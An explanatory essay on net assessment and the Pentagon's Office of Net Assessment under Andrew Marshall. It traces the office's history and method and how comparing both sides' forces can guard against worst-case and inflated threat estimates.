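# Net assessment and the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment as a check on worst-case estimates

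## Worst-case estimates and why the Pentagon set up an office to compare forces

Net assessment is a way of judging military power by comparing a country's own forces, plans and trends with a rival's. An analyst works out how the two sides would meet and react to each other, and takes account of the weaknesses of both. From 1973 the method was practiced mainly in the Office of Net Assessment (ONA), a small Pentagon office that wrote these comparisons for the American secretary of defense. Andrew Marshall ran it until 2015. He had come to government from the RAND Corporation, a think tank originally built around Air Force research. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed in March 2025.

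One argument for net assessment is that it guards against exaggerated estimates of an enemy. People tend to use "exaggerated" to mean several different things, and testing the argument requires separating them first.

### Estimates, plans and exaggeration

A one-sided estimate describes a rival's forces without setting them against one's own. "The Soviet Union has 300 bombers" is a one-sided estimate. It may be perfectly accurate, and intelligence services produce such figures every day, but it leaves open whether the 300 bombers could get past the defenses in front of them. Schutte (2015), in *Casting Net Assessment*, a biography of Marshall up to 1973, quotes a paper from 1966 in which Marshall called the tabulating of forces an evasion of the real problem, because a table shows nothing about how one country's forces would cope with another's. (Schutte, an Air Force officer, worked partly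 from interviews with Marshall and from material Marshall opened to him, and he plainly admires his subject.)

A worst-case estimate assumes the most dangerous plausible value, or one near it, for each uncertain quantity. If a rival has between 200 and 400 bombers, the worst-case figure is 400 or close to it.

A general who has to hold a line may reasonably want enough troops to stop a bigger attack than he expects, even though they cost more, because having too few could lose the war. His planning figure becomes misleading when a report presents it as the likely size of the attack. Cautious readers then add their own margin, and no one can tell how much of the final number is based on evidence. In the early 1960s Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA's Office of National Estimates, opposed giving military planners several alternative projections of Soviet forces because, as Schutte quotes him,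 the tendency would "inevitably be to inject the worst case philosophy into all estimates".

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence available at the time supports. An analyst can read thin evidence fairly and still greatly overestimate a threat, which is an error rather than inflation. Whether the "missile gap" of the late 1950s was an error or inflation depends on what analysts could have known then.

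Schutte describes a case that looks more like inflation. In 1969 Air Force analysts believed that the SS-9, a heavy Soviet missile, was highly accurate, and CIA analysts disagreed. The Nixon administration, which was asking Congress for a multibillion-dollar antimissile program, endorsed the Air Force's figures. Schutte calls those figures hyperbolic and says the administration chose them out of political expediency. His source, though, is the memoir of Richard Helms, the CIA director who lost the argument, so the claim about motive comes from someone with a stake in the dispute.

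### How caution compounds

Most estimates of a military force are made by multiplying several uncertain numbers, so small margins in each one compound. In an invented example, an analyst can estimate a rival's warheads only by multiplying four guesses: the number of missile plants, the missiles each plant makes in a year, the years of production so far, and the warheads on each missile. The median guesses (those as likely to be too low as too high) are 4 plants, 20 missiles, 2 years and 2 warheads, for a total of 320 warheads.

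Now the analyst decides to be careful, and sets each input at its 90th percentile, the value it has only a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. Suppose that in each case this comes to 1.5 times the median. The inputs become 6, 30, 3 and 3, and the answer becomes 1,620 warheads. The whole increase comes from

1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 5.06

If the four inputs are independent, the chance that all of them are as bad as the analyst assumed is 0.1 to the fourth power, or 1 in 10,000, even though no single step looks reckless.

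The chance that the rival has 1,620 warheads or more is higher than that, because other combinations could also produce such a total, such as one very high input and three middling ones. If each input follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a common choice for quantities that multiply), the chance is about 1 in 190, still far below the one in ten the analyst had in mind. On the same assumption, the 90th percentile for the total is 720 warheads, or 2.25 times the median. A planner who wants a one-in-ten margin should therefore plan for 720 rather than 1,620, and a report on what the rival probably has should give a figure near 320 with a range around it.

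This result depends heavily on the assumption that the four inputs are independent. If the rival's leaders have secretly ordered a crash program, there may be more plants, busier plants and more warheads on each missile. If the four inputs always rose and fell together, the chance of all four being that bad would be one in ten, and 1,620 would be a fair 90th-percentile estimate. Someone can therefore reasonably defend a very high figure by arguing that the unknowns are linked, but that argument needs evidence of the link, which setting each input high out of habit does not provide.

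An overestimate can also be partly self-fulfilling. Imagine two countries that each want only to match the other, but overestimate the other's forces by 20 percent. Both start with 100 units. The first counts 120 on the other side and builds up to 120. The second counts those 120 as 144 and builds up to 144. After each builds up once more, they have about 173 and 207. Forces have roughly doubled, although neither government wanted an advantage, and each can point to the other's buildup as proof that it was right to worry. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma: the steps one state takes to feel safer make its rival less safe, and the rival's response undoes the first state's gain in safety.

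The strength of this loop depends on how closely each government responds to the other, and Marshall doubted that the Soviet Union responded closely. Schutte recounts that in the late 1960s Marshall drew up propositions for predicting Soviet forces. He argued that the interests of the separate parts of a military establishment do much to shape its forces, that parts of the Soviet military fought to keep their shares of the budget and mostly succeeded, and that secrecy made Soviet choices even more bureaucratic than Western ones. If he was right, the Soviet Union would have built much of its arsenal regardless of American estimates, and correcting those estimates would have slowed the arms race less than the simple model implies.

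### From the Net Evaluation Subcommittee to the Pentagon

American officials had made narrow comparisons of the two sides since the early Cold War. In January 1953 President Truman set up a subcommittee of the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body for foreign and defense policy, to evaluate the Soviet Union's "net capabilities" to injure the United States directly. Successive administrations renewed it annually for the next 11 years as the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, under the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its members studied how a nuclear exchange between the two countries might unfold. They considered only nuclear forces and looked no more than two years ahead.

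Robert McNamara, secretary of defense under Kennedy and Johnson, thought the subcommittee redundant and abolished it in 1964. Schutte considers the timing poor. The Limited Test Ban Treaty had come into force the previous October, after which American monitors could learn much less about Soviet weapons from air samples. Analysts came to rely more on technical extrapolation, where stacked margins do the most harm. A smaller Pentagon staff under Fred Wikner soon took the subcommittee's place, comparing American and Soviet weapons and the science behind them. Wikner went to RAND for help and found Marshall, among others.

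Marshall grew up near Detroit, did factory work during the Second World War and studied at the University of Chicago before joining RAND in 1949. By the late 1960s he was tired of systems analysis, which McNamara had brought into the Pentagon. Systems analysts take a task, such as destroying a list of targets, and look for the cheapest way to do it. Marshall thought this led people to ask the wrong question. He saw the United States in a very long contest of move and countermove with the Soviet Union, and he wanted to know how well the United States was doing.

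In September 1969 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, asked Marshall to review the intelligence reaching the White House. Marshall also wrote most of what he later regarded as his first national net assessment, for a small panel that Kissinger had commissioned in 1970. He worked on it with his friend James Schlesinger, an economist who had also come from RAND. The assessment mostly listed gaps. The United States lacked intelligence on Soviet logistics and unit readiness, and had no adequate method for judging how the two sides' forces would perform against each other in a particular contingency. Marshall recommended a national study lasting 12 to 18 months.

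Meanwhile the Blue Ribbon Defense Panel, which was studying how to reform the Pentagon, had come to a similar idea. In the spring of 1970, one of its members asked Marshall to recommend in his intelligence report that the NSC have a net assessment activity. Marshall agreed with the idea but thought it did not belong in that report. The panel's final report then proposed a net assessment group answering directly to the secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, who did not act on the proposal.

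Nixon's November 1971 directive on intelligence reform created a net assessment group inside the NSC, in a paragraph that someone had added to Marshall's draft without telling him. The group was to review all intelligence products and compare American and foreign capabilities. Laird saw Kissinger gathering yet more power, so within weeks he created a rival post of director of net assessment in his own department, but left it vacant. Marshall agreed in January 1972 to lead the NSC group and hired a secretary and two military officers, but the stalemate held up almost all assessment work that year. Kissinger chose to wait until Laird had left office. The National Security Council's *Program for National Net Assessment* (1973), a study memorandum dated 29 March, finally went to the secretaries of state and defense and the director of central intelligence.

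By July 1973 Schlesinger was secretary of defense and wanted Marshall at the Pentagon. Marshall was reluctant, since he and his wife had kept their house in California and had never meant to stay in Washington for long. In August he sent Schlesinger a letter about what the new secretary should try to achieve. It contains the clearest early statement of the case against worst-case estimates. Marshall wrote that American analysts were dealing largely with fictional opponents. When they knew nothing about some part of the Soviet military, they assumed that it had no problems or that the Soviets would use their weapons as well as possible. "Analysis has been excessively worst-case," he added, "even when it nominally is not so." He argued that net assessment should compare American forces with the most accurate and complete picture of the opponent available.

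Marshall's complaint was sharper than the usual one about alarmism because he was describing worst cases that analysts produced unintentionally. An analyst can aim for a best estimate throughout and still produce a worst case by assuming, wherever evidence is missing, that the enemy is competent.

Marshall wanted accuracy because it would help the United States compete. In the same letter, he told Schlesinger that the Soviets had caught up in key areas, and urged him to look for American advantages, steer the competition toward them and make the Soviets' problems harder. A few years earlier, in a RAND paper, he had argued that the United States should care more about improving its position in the arms competition than about stabilizing it. The letter was advice to a friend who was trying to recruit him, so it is good evidence of what Marshall intended but not of what the office later achieved.

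Schlesinger got his way that autumn and took over both Marshall's small staff and the responsibility for national net assessments. The Department of Defense's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, part of an official history, counts the move among his legacies and explains that Watergate had absorbed Nixon and left Schlesinger unusually free to do as he liked. Schutte gives Marshall's first day as director as 18 October 1973, but the historical office of the Department of Defense (2026) lists his tenure as running from 16 November 1973 to 5 January 2015.

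### Charge, staff and budget

The office's formal charge sits in Directive 5111.11, which the Pentagon has reissued several times. The version from December 2009, the Department of Defense's *Director of Net Assessment* (2009), defines net assessment as "the comparative analysis of military, technological, political, economic, and other factors" that govern the relative military capability of nations. The stated purpose is to identify problems and opportunities that deserve senior officials' attention. Under the directive the director must:

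- assess the standing, trends and future prospects of American military capabilities in comparison with those of other countries, whether by region, by mission or by weapon;
- cover tactics and doctrine as well as equipment;
- keep a library of historical data on both foreign and American forces;
- supply objective analyses of policy and strategy, on request or where needed.

The director reports straight to the secretary and the deputy secretary of defense, and may obtain information from the rest of the department.

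The 2009 directive does not require ONA to check other agencies' estimates for exaggeration, whereas Nixon's 1971 order had told the NSC group to review and evaluate all intelligence products. The directive describes working with the intelligence agencies on joint assessments and identifying opportunities as well as threats. If ONA did restrain worst-case estimates, it did so as a by-product of comparing the two sides carefully, and its effect depended on how much attention the secretary gave its work. The Pentagon issued a later version of the directive, *Director of Net Assessment*, in April 2020.

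The office was small. The Nation's *The Man From ONA*, a profile written when Marshall was 78, counted a staff of twelve. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, gave a similar figure of a dozen or so, with a research budget of roughly $20 million. A New York Times report carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) put the office's cost at $10 million to $20 million a year, against $850 billion for the Pentagon as a whole. Even at the top of that range, ONA took about one in every 42,000 dollars of the Pentagon's budget.

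The office spent much of its money on outside research. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of the Office of Net Assessment's Contract Administration Procedures* (2022) counted 92 contracts worth $35.4 million between fiscal year 2016 and the first quarter of fiscal year 2021, or a little under $7 million a year. That total understates what the office bought because it leaves out work by federally funded research centers. The office used contractors' studies and data gathered by its own staff for a range of products, including historical studies and speculative work on future wars. The net assessments themselves were highly classified, and each could take several years to write.

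## How a net assessment is made

Analysts learned to write net assessments mostly by working with people who already wrote them. In *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*, Skypek (2010) found a few articles on the method by former practitioners and the courses they taught at a handful of universities, but no textbooks. Experts define the method differently, and the definition an analyst adopts affects what he has to study.

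### Five definitions

Marshall (1966) argued in *Problems of Estimating Military Power* that estimating a country's military power requires asking how its forces would deal with a particular opponent in particular circumstances. He doubted that military power is transitive, meaning that if A is stronger than B, and B is stronger than C, then A is stronger than C. Suppose that A's submarines can sink B's large warships, B's large warships can sink C's small patrol ships, and C's patrol ships are good at hunting A's submarines. Then none of the three navies is the strongest, and any ranking of them would mislead. Marshall's estimate therefore needed three things: one's own forces, the opponent's forces, and a way of calculating how they would fare against each other in specified situations.

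By 1972 Marshall was working at the NSC and had a fuller definition. In a memo on the nature and scope of net assessments, he called a net assessment a "careful comparison of U.S. weapon systems, forces, and policies" with those of other countries. (Skypek's footnotes date the memo to April 1973.) The comparison was to cover doctrine, training, logistics, the likely performance of equipment in different environments, and how each side's habits in designing and buying weapons affected the weapons' cost and delivery times. *Surviving and Shaping Long-Term Competitions*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the memo at greater length, including Marshall's statement that net assessment "is intended to be diagnostic".

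Skypek quotes definitions from two people who worked in Marshall's office. Eliot Cohen, a military assistant there in the 1980s, called net assessment "the appraisal of military balances". Stephen Rosen, a civilian assistant, called it "the analysis of the interaction of national security establishments in peacetime and war". Skypek defines it as a comparative, diagnostic and forward-looking framework that draws on several disciplines to evaluate long-term political and military competitions between states. Bracken, a Yale professor who had worked with the method's practitioners for many years, describes it in *Net Assessment* (2006) as a practice, like managing a business, made up of skills that people can improve.

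The Cold War contest between Soviet submarines and the American forces that hunted them shows how these definitions differ. An analyst following Cohen's definition could ask only who would win at sea if war began this year. Rosen's definition includes peacetime, so the analyst would also ask how the Soviet navy would respond if the United States bought better sonar. Skypek would want to see trends over several decades. Bracken would apply the same way of thinking outside war, and suggests the Army's dealings with a contractor as a subject.

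All five would agree that someone who studies only the Soviet submarines is not doing net assessment. Marshall and Skypek also include diagnosis in the definition, while Cohen's and Rosen's one-sentence definitions leave open whether the analyst may recommend anything.

### From choosing a competition to naming opportunities

Skypek, adapting Cohen, lists four pillars of a net assessment (trends, doctrine, asymmetries and scenarios) and says their order does not matter. An analyst also has to choose a subject, find out how the rival sees it, and report what remains uncertain and what the comparison means for his own side. Marshall touched on most of this in February 1974, in nine pages of comments to Rear Admiral Harry Train on a naval assessment Train had prepared. The comments are now public as the Department of Defense's *Comments on the US/Soviet Navy Net Assessment* (1974).

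The first decision is which competition to assess. Skypek divides assessments into geographical ones, such as the balance in Northeast Asia, and functional ones, such as the balance at sea. As secretary of defense, Schlesinger thought in terms of three key balances: strategic nuclear forces, forces in Central Europe, and navies. Choosing well takes some political judgment. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *Sino-U.S. Competition and U.S. Security* argues, for example, that analysts can say little of use about the military competition with China without understanding the political competition beneath it.

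Marshall thought that the Navy had not defined its missions well. He wrote that people who discussed "sea control" were usually vague about which seas they meant and for what purpose. The United States could not hope to control the Barents Sea in a war with the Soviet Union, at least at first, and buying forces to try would probably be a mistake. But most people would agree that defending the sea lanes was vital. It is therefore more useful for an analyst to ask whether Soviet submarines could cut the sea lanes that the United States would need in a European war than to ask which navy is stronger.

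The next step is to study long trends. Net assessments examine patterns of behavior going back 20 years or more, according to a 1990 Institute for Defense Analyses report summarized by USAID, the American foreign aid agency. Skypek describes scenarios that look 20 to 25 years ahead. Looking at long periods reveals changes that are easy to miss from one year to the next. Bracken gives the example of China's missiles facing Taiwan, which increased from almost none to more than 800 in the two decades before he wrote.

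Trends can also mislead when an analyst loses track of the starting point. Train's charts showed the American navy shrinking relative to the Soviet one. Marshall accepted the trend but saw little evidence that the Soviets had reached parity, because the charts did not show how far ahead the United States had been at the start. He was also surprised to read that the Soviet Union could outbuild the United States. Between 1968 and 1972, a hard period for the American navy, the United States had produced 1,513,000 tons of warships and support ships, and the Soviet Union 511,000.

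The analyst then looks for asymmetries, which are differences in aims, doctrine, geography, organization or equipment that a count of weapons misses. Train had compared the two sides' antisubmarine forces platform by platform. Marshall was sure that this greatly understated the American advantage, because American equipment was better, and he suggested weighting each platform by its chance of destroying a target in a standard situation. To use invented figures, 10 aircraft that each have a 30 percent chance of sinking a submarine would sink three on average, the same as 30 aircraft with a 10 percent chance each. He also complained that naval studies usually ignored allies and the other American services. Air Force fighters based in Iceland and Norway, for example, could shoot down Soviet bombers before they came within range of American ships.

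One asymmetry in the memo made the American position look worse. The Soviet navy had the easier job, since it only had to stop the United States from using the sea, while the American navy had to keep the sea usable. Marshall therefore doubted that a fleet equal to the Soviet one would be enough.

The rival may measure the balance differently, and will act on its own measure. Marshall's 1966 paper describes a 1958 conference on surprise attack, where Western delegates wanted to monitor missiles and long-range bombers. The Soviet delegates argued that no surprise attack was possible without mobilizing ground forces, so inspectors needed to watch only a narrow zone in Central Europe. Each side tried to persuade the other, but Marshall thought the West could have offered to let the Soviets watch Western ground forces in exchange for watching Soviet missiles. He argued that no one proposed this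 because negotiators assumed a fair arrangement had to be symmetrical. In the submarine case, an analyst would want to know whether Soviet admirals judged their submarines by merchant ships sunk, by carriers kept at a distance, or by some measure Americans had not considered.

People's beliefs about a balance can be wrong. Bracken cites the journalist John Gunther, who interviewed leaders in six countries in the summer of 1941 and reported that Britain was the strongest military power in Asia, a claim Japan disproved within months.

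Scenarios then put the forces into particular wars. Suppose that the Soviet navy has 100 attack submarines, and that half of them can sail when war begins. (All the numbers here are invented.) To reach the convoys and to return home, each boat must cross a barrier of American hunters, who have a 10 percent chance of sinking it at each crossing. A boat that gets through sinks two ships, and each patrol lasts 30 days. In a three-week war each boat has time for one attack, and the Soviet navy sinks

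50 × 2 × 0.9 = 90 ships

In a 90-day war there is time for three patrols. A boat has to survive one crossing to make its first attack, three to make its second and five to make its third, so the total is

50 × 2 × (0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵) ≈ 222 ships

If the United States spends heavily on the barrier and raises the chance of sinking a submarine to 30 percent per crossing, losses fall by about 100 ships in the long war, from 222 to 121, but by only 20 in the short one, from 90 to 70. The number of Soviet submarines is the same in both scenarios.

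Marshall made a similar argument to Train. Navy analysts had long planned for a "War at Sea", a purely naval war with the Soviet Union. He wrote that this framework "maximizes the threat" while placing the whole burden of responding on the Navy, and that it pointed toward spending more on antisubmarine forces. He thought those forces would help much less in the wars then considered plausible, such as a short war in Europe, a clash in the eastern Mediterranean or a limited war in the Persian Gulf. Intelligence on Soviet supplies suggested that Moscow was planning for a war of only a few weeks in Europe, in which airlift might matter more than convoys.

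An assessment should also state its main uncertainties. In the invented war, an intelligence service could probably count the 100 submarines fairly well, but the chance of sinking one at the barrier would be much harder to estimate. Marshall pressed Train on a similar uncertainty. The Navy's charts showed a dramatic swing toward the United States once it deployed Harpoon, a new antiship missile. Marshall asked why the Navy had not done this earlier if it was so easy, whether the missile was really that good, and whether the Soviets would fail to respond. Skypek reports, citing Rosen and Cohen, that the Pentagon's data on even its own forces were often imprecise or out of date, and that the services were not always eager to give a civilian office evidence of their weaknesses.

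Finally, the analyst names problems and opportunities. Skypek quotes four questions that Marshall wanted answered: whether the United States has a problem, how big it is, whether it is getting worse or better, and what is causing it. In the naval case, Marshall rejected the pessimism he often heard, but thought it just as unwarranted to rely on Harpoon to transform the balance. He saw an opportunity in the American lead in computers, electro-optics and lasers. An opportunity may also lie in a cost-imposing strategy, in which a country chooses its own forces to make a rival spend more or spend on less threatening things.

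### Diagnosis without recommendations

A net assessment normally ends there, without advising the secretary what to buy or do. This rule dates from the method's beginnings in government. A working group that Marshall chaired in 1973 concluded that the primary role of net assessment should be "diagnosis", meaning clarifying emerging problems and opportunities. Kissinger reported in *National Security Decision Memorandum 224* that President Nixon had approved the group's proposals. Bracken explains the restriction as a division of labor in which policymakers choose the strategy and analysts describe the situation.

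Leaving recommendations out of a net assessment also has a practical benefit. An analyst who recommends a weapon has a stake in the threat that justifies it, just as an admiral who wants more destroyers has a reason to overcount Soviet submarines. An analyst who recommends nothing has less reason to exaggerate.

The line between diagnosis and advice is thin, however. Marshall told Train that for the more plausible wars "what we really need" was more numerous and flexible offensive forces. He was commenting on someone else's assessment, where he may have felt freer to advise, but the statement follows so directly from his diagnosis that leaving it out would have changed little. An ONA study of military innovation, published by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA) in Washington, keeps to the rule in form by listing questions for officials, such as how to foster innovation.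 But the answers it suggests in parentheses, such as new career paths for officers, leave little doubt about which policies it favors.

### How other analysts would study the submarines

The Pentagon had many other ways of studying the same submarines, and a net assessor might draw on all of them.

| Kind of analysis | Its question about the submarines | What a net assessor would add |
|---|---|---|
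| Intelligence estimate | How many submarines does the Soviet navy have, and how good are they? | The American forces that would hunt them, and the weaknesses of those forces |
| Systems analysis | What is the cheapest way to keep convoy losses below a set level? | Whether protecting convoys is the right task |
| Campaign model | How many ships would the submarines sink in a 90-day war, on stated assumptions? | Other wars, human error, and the peacetime years before the fighting |
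| War game | What would people playing the two sides decide to do? | Trends and data showing whether the players' choices are realistic |
| Red team | How could a clever Soviet commander get past the barrier? | Whether real Soviet commanders have the boats, training and freedom to do it |

Bracken traces the word "net" to the first of these differences. A company's net profit is what remains after subtracting costs from revenue, and a net assessment likewise takes account of both sides' actions. He thinks large organizations are bad at studying the two sides together, because intelligence agencies study the enemy, military staffs study their own forces, and each guards its information. He says RAND analysts in the 1950s overestimated the Soviet nuclear threat because they did not know that Soviet Bison and Bear bombers had such serious engine trouble that most could not have reached the United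 States. A few intelligence officials knew this but could not discuss it. Bracken cites no document for the story, so it illustrates the problem but is weak evidence of how much damage the secrecy did.

Systems analysts do compare the two sides. In 1966 Marshall called their studies, where they existed, the most sophisticated attempts to estimate military power, because the analysts worked out how conflicts would end instead of just counting forces. But he worried about the choice of task and scenario. He recalled a 1968 Navy study of antisubmarine forces that he believed had found it better to buy more of the ships that needed protecting, such as carriers, than to buy more protection. An analyst who had fixed the number of carriers at the start could not have reached that answer.

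A campaign model calculates how a war would unfold, and the submarine arithmetic above is a very small example. The best-known campaign models for land war are force-ratio models, which predict losses and advances from the relative size of two armies. Bracken says that net assessors rarely use complex computer models, because modelers often choose assumptions for convenience and say little about the uncertainties. Net assessors prefer to use simple models and think at length about what the results mean.

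The last two rows of the table are easy to confuse because a war game also has a Red team. In the basic game that Skypek describes, Red plays the adversary, Blue plays the United States or its allies, and a Control team referees. A red team on its own only attacks its own side's plan to find weaknesses. This is a good way to show what an enemy could do, but the team's members try to be as clever as possible, and an actual navy may be less clever.

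### Why armed forces do not follow one plan

Marshall thought that most analysts got this last point wrong. They explained Soviet weapons by assuming that the country's leaders had a doctrine and a set of goals and bought whatever best served them. He and his RAND colleague Joseph Loftus had reconstructed how Soviet forces developed from 1945 to the early 1960s, and they concluded that such explanations were substantially wrong. Budget bargaining among the parts of the Soviet military explained those forces better.

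Marshall's 1966 paper offers several reasons to expect this of any military. Most of each year's budget goes to programs already under way, which leaves little for a change of direction. Senior officials choose among the few options their subordinates send up, and may simply take the first satisfactory one. Organizations also turn memorable past episodes into general rules, often unwisely. Even published arguments about strategy may reflect competition for resources within the military. When a Soviet tank marshal argued against shifting money to rockets, Western analysts treated his view as a personal opinion about modern war, but Marshall thought the officer was probably speaking for the tank forces.

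A RAND planning game called SAFE supported the argument. Players designed American and Soviet forces under budget limits, and their designs were too efficient, like those of the imaginary Soviet planner that Marshall objected to. The players dropped outdated weapons quickly, pursued one coherent policy, and spent more on research and new equipment, and less on manpower and maintenance, than real militaries do.

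*Surviving and Shaping Long-Term Competitions* describes a forecast that failed in the same way. RAND analysts expected the Soviet Union to move its bomber bases deep into the interior, along the Trans-Siberian Railway, where American bombers would have had more trouble reaching them. Instead, the Soviets kept their bombers near the borders, on exposed runways built when aircraft had shorter ranges. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) describes a similar puzzle, in which Soviet planners planned smaller intercontinental forces than Americans had expected and favored shorter-range weapons. Schlesinger's explanation was that Soviet leaders had been preparing above all for another attack from Western Europe since the German invasion of 1941.

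The organizational view undercuts worst-case estimates by changing what an analyst should assume when evidence is missing. If the Soviet Union were a single rational planner, the natural guess for any unknown would be the choice most dangerous to the United States. That choice is possible but usually unlikely if a bureaucracy produces the forces. For example, an analyst who does not know how many Soviet submarines can sail should start from how navies usually maintain their boats instead of assuming that every one is ready. Marshall made the same point to Train, writing that people who wanted to size American forces by Soviet capabilities generally went on to credit the Soviets with capabilities they lacked, such as perfect intelligence or perfectly unified leadership.

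The view does not show how inefficient the rival is. Marshall admitted in 1966 that no one yet understood military bureaucracies well enough to predict their choices more than four or five years ahead. The view also does not always lower an estimate. Soviet military journals stagnated under Stalin, yet in those years the Soviet Union began its atomic weapons and missile programs and built up its air defenses. An analyst who judged the Soviet military by its journals would have missed its most revolutionary period since the war.

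In *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall* (The National Interest, 2014), a hostile review of an admiring biography, the political scientist Michael Desch accused Marshall of applying the idea inconsistently. Desch asked why Marshall treated Soviet weapons as evidence of the worst intentions if they came mainly from internal politics. He also noted that Marshall had once criticized the idea that arms races run on action and reaction, but wrote in 1999 that "every action creates a reaction". The second charge is weaker than it looks, because Marshall had already listed patterns of reaction to American forces among the habits worth studying in 1966, and a bureaucracy can respond to a rival in its own predictable way. The first is harder to answer. A submarine is dangerous whatever the reason for building it, but on Marshall's theory an analyst can infer rather little from it about what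 Soviet leaders meant to do.

### Is the method too vague to test?

Desch complained more broadly that no one could clearly define the method. He described it as offering much diagnosis but little prescription. Marshall once advised Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld to think of the Soviet competition as a game of chess, but did not tell him what moves to make. Desch suggested that net assessment may have lasted so long because it was "so oracular and nebulous".

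Officials complained from the start that net assessment was vague. The National Security Council file on the early program records that in September 1972 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird opposed a proposed study partly because there was no well-understood method for it. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, objected in 1973 that the concept was ill-defined and that civilians should not be making military assessments. Both men were protecting their own authority, but Marshall largely agreed with them about the method. According to Skypek, Marshall believed in 1972 that the necessary analytic methods did not yet exist, and that the most productive resource was "sustained hard intellectual effort". In March 1973 he told Kissinger that an interagency group on how to do net assessment was unlikely to produce much of value.

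Among people close to the practitioners, Bracken gives the fullest defense of working without fixed steps. He argues that net assessors take up problems that have little structure at first, and that a method with fixed steps would require them to know the structure in advance, while scenarios, war games, trends and judgment do not. He adds that large organizations often fail because no one has made any estimate at all. At a Pentagon briefing Bracken attended in the 1970s, the strategist Herman Kahn said that he and his colleagues were the world's experts on ending a nuclear war. When challenged, Kahn said that he had put two junior people on the problem for a couple of days, and that this was more thought than the whole Department of Defense had given it.

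Calling net assessment a practice explains well why it has no formula, but it does not help a secretary of defense tell a good assessment from a bad one. Medicine is a practice too, and doctors learn which treatments work by tracking what happens to patients. Bracken compares net assessors to investors, some of whom make much more money than others from the same public information, but anyone can check investors' returns. By Desch's count, ONA had produced about 25 net assessments by 2014, and the government had declassified only one, a 1992 report on how new technology was changing war. The innovation study that CSBA published would be a poor sample of the rest because, by its own description, it was not typical of the office's assessments and made very little use of classified information.

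Outsiders therefore cannot check whether two teams given the same evidence would reach similar conclusions, or how often the office's forecasts came true. They can still test individual claims. For example, Marshall judged in 1974 that a count of platforms understated the American lead over Soviet submarines. Records of how often each navy found the other's submarines could show whether he was right.

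## Why comparing both sides should reduce overestimates, and where the argument can fail

Marshall's complaint about fictional opponents suggests a remedy, which is to judge the rival's forces together with one's own. The argument that this reduces overestimates has four premises:

1. One-sided estimates leave out the rival's problems and one's own strengths.
2. A comparison forces both into view.
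3. The person making the comparison has no budget to defend, and so has less reason to exaggerate.
4. Leaders act on the result.

### What a one-sided estimate leaves out

Raymond Garthoff, a former American ambassador who writes on Soviet affairs, gives an example in his chapter of *Watching the Bear*, Haines and Leggett's collection of essays on the CIA's Cold War analysis. In 1982 CIA analysts noticed that the annual estimates of Soviet strategic forces had projected too much modernization since the mid-1970s. The forecast for any single weapon might look reasonable, but buying all of them would have required a massive increase in Soviet spending, which was very unlikely. The estimates had in effect left out one of the rival's problems, its limited budget.

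But the analysts found this mistake without comparing anything to American forces. A careful estimate of the rival alone can cover its budget, broken engines and badly trained crews, and by definition leaves out only the strengths of one's own side.

Omissions can also hide how dangerous a rival is. Skypek cites Marshall's example of 1940, when Germany defeated French and British forces that were at least as large overall. The Germans were using their forces in new ways, which a count of tanks and men would not have shown. So the premise that the missing facts are mostly reassuring can hold only for a particular rival at a particular time. It is plausible for the Soviet Union. Garthoff concludes that American estimates generally overstated the Soviet threat throughout the Cold War, although not every error came from an omission.

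### Asking the question both ways

A comparison can also change how analysts think about the facts they already have. Jeffrey Friedman of Dartmouth College surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, and collected 63,130 probability judgments. He reports in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) that statements the officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true only 57 percent of the time, while statements they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. The officials were overconfident in both directions, but more so when they believed a statement than when they doubted it.

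Friedman confirmed this leaning by reversing the wording of some questions. In one example from Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), half the participants judged the chances that the Islamic State had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and the other half judged the reverse. The two averages should add up to about 100 percent, but people who tend to believe whatever statement they are given will push the total higher.

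The same could happen with a military estimate. Suppose an analyst gives Red, the rival, a 70 percent chance of breaking through the lines of Blue, his own side. If asked separately how likely Blue is to hold, he might say 60 percent. The two add up to more than 100 percent, so at least one must be too high, but he finds this out only if he asks both questions.

These were quick survey answers, and finished intelligence may be better. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts that found too little confidence. He also notes that a leaning toward false positives can make each side overrate its own chances in a war. An analyst who asks only whether Blue would hold may therefore overestimate the defense instead of the threat.

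### Judging both sides by one standard

A comparison brings both sides' strengths and weaknesses into view only if it accounts for factors such as readiness as well as the amount of equipment. In an invented example, Red has 3,000 tanks and Blue has 2,000, so Red leads by 1.5 to 1 on paper. If 50 percent of Red's tanks and 80 percent of Blue's are ready to fight, Red can use 1,500 and Blue 1,600, so Red no longer leads.

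Now suppose the analyst knows about Blue's broken tanks but accepts Red's paper strength. His comparison becomes 3,000 to 1,600, or almost 1.9 to 1. That is twice the true ratio and less accurate than the raw count, even though he has learned something true about his own side.

This mistake is easy to make because Blue's mechanics report broken tanks to headquarters, while Red keeps its repair records secret. If the analyst assumes that the rival has no problems, as Marshall said American analysts did, then each broken tank that Blue reports makes Red look stronger by comparison. An analyst who makes the opposite mistake, discounting Red's tanks but trusting Blue's paper figures, gets 1,500 to 2,000 and is wrongly reassured.

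A comparison therefore corrects overestimates only when the analyst judges both sides by one standard. That means applying the same test of readiness to both and treating doubt about each in the same way. If a "ready" Blue tank is one that can fight for a week, a "ready" Red tank must also be able to fight for a week, not just drive in a parade. If Red's readiness could be anywhere between 40 and 80 percent, the analyst should report that Red has between 0.75 and 1.5 usable tanks for each of Blue's. The readiness rates themselves can differ. If the analyst knows nothing about Red's repairs and uses Blue's 80 percent for both sides, he gets 2,400 to 1,600, which is 1.5 to 1 again. That is better than 1.9 but still too high.

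The standard must also specify whose forces count. In the early 1980s, CIA analysts and some members of Congress wanted to compare NATO with the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. According to Garthoff, people who wanted to emphasize the Soviet threat preferred to compare the Soviet Union with the United States alone, because including America's allies would have made the threat look smaller.

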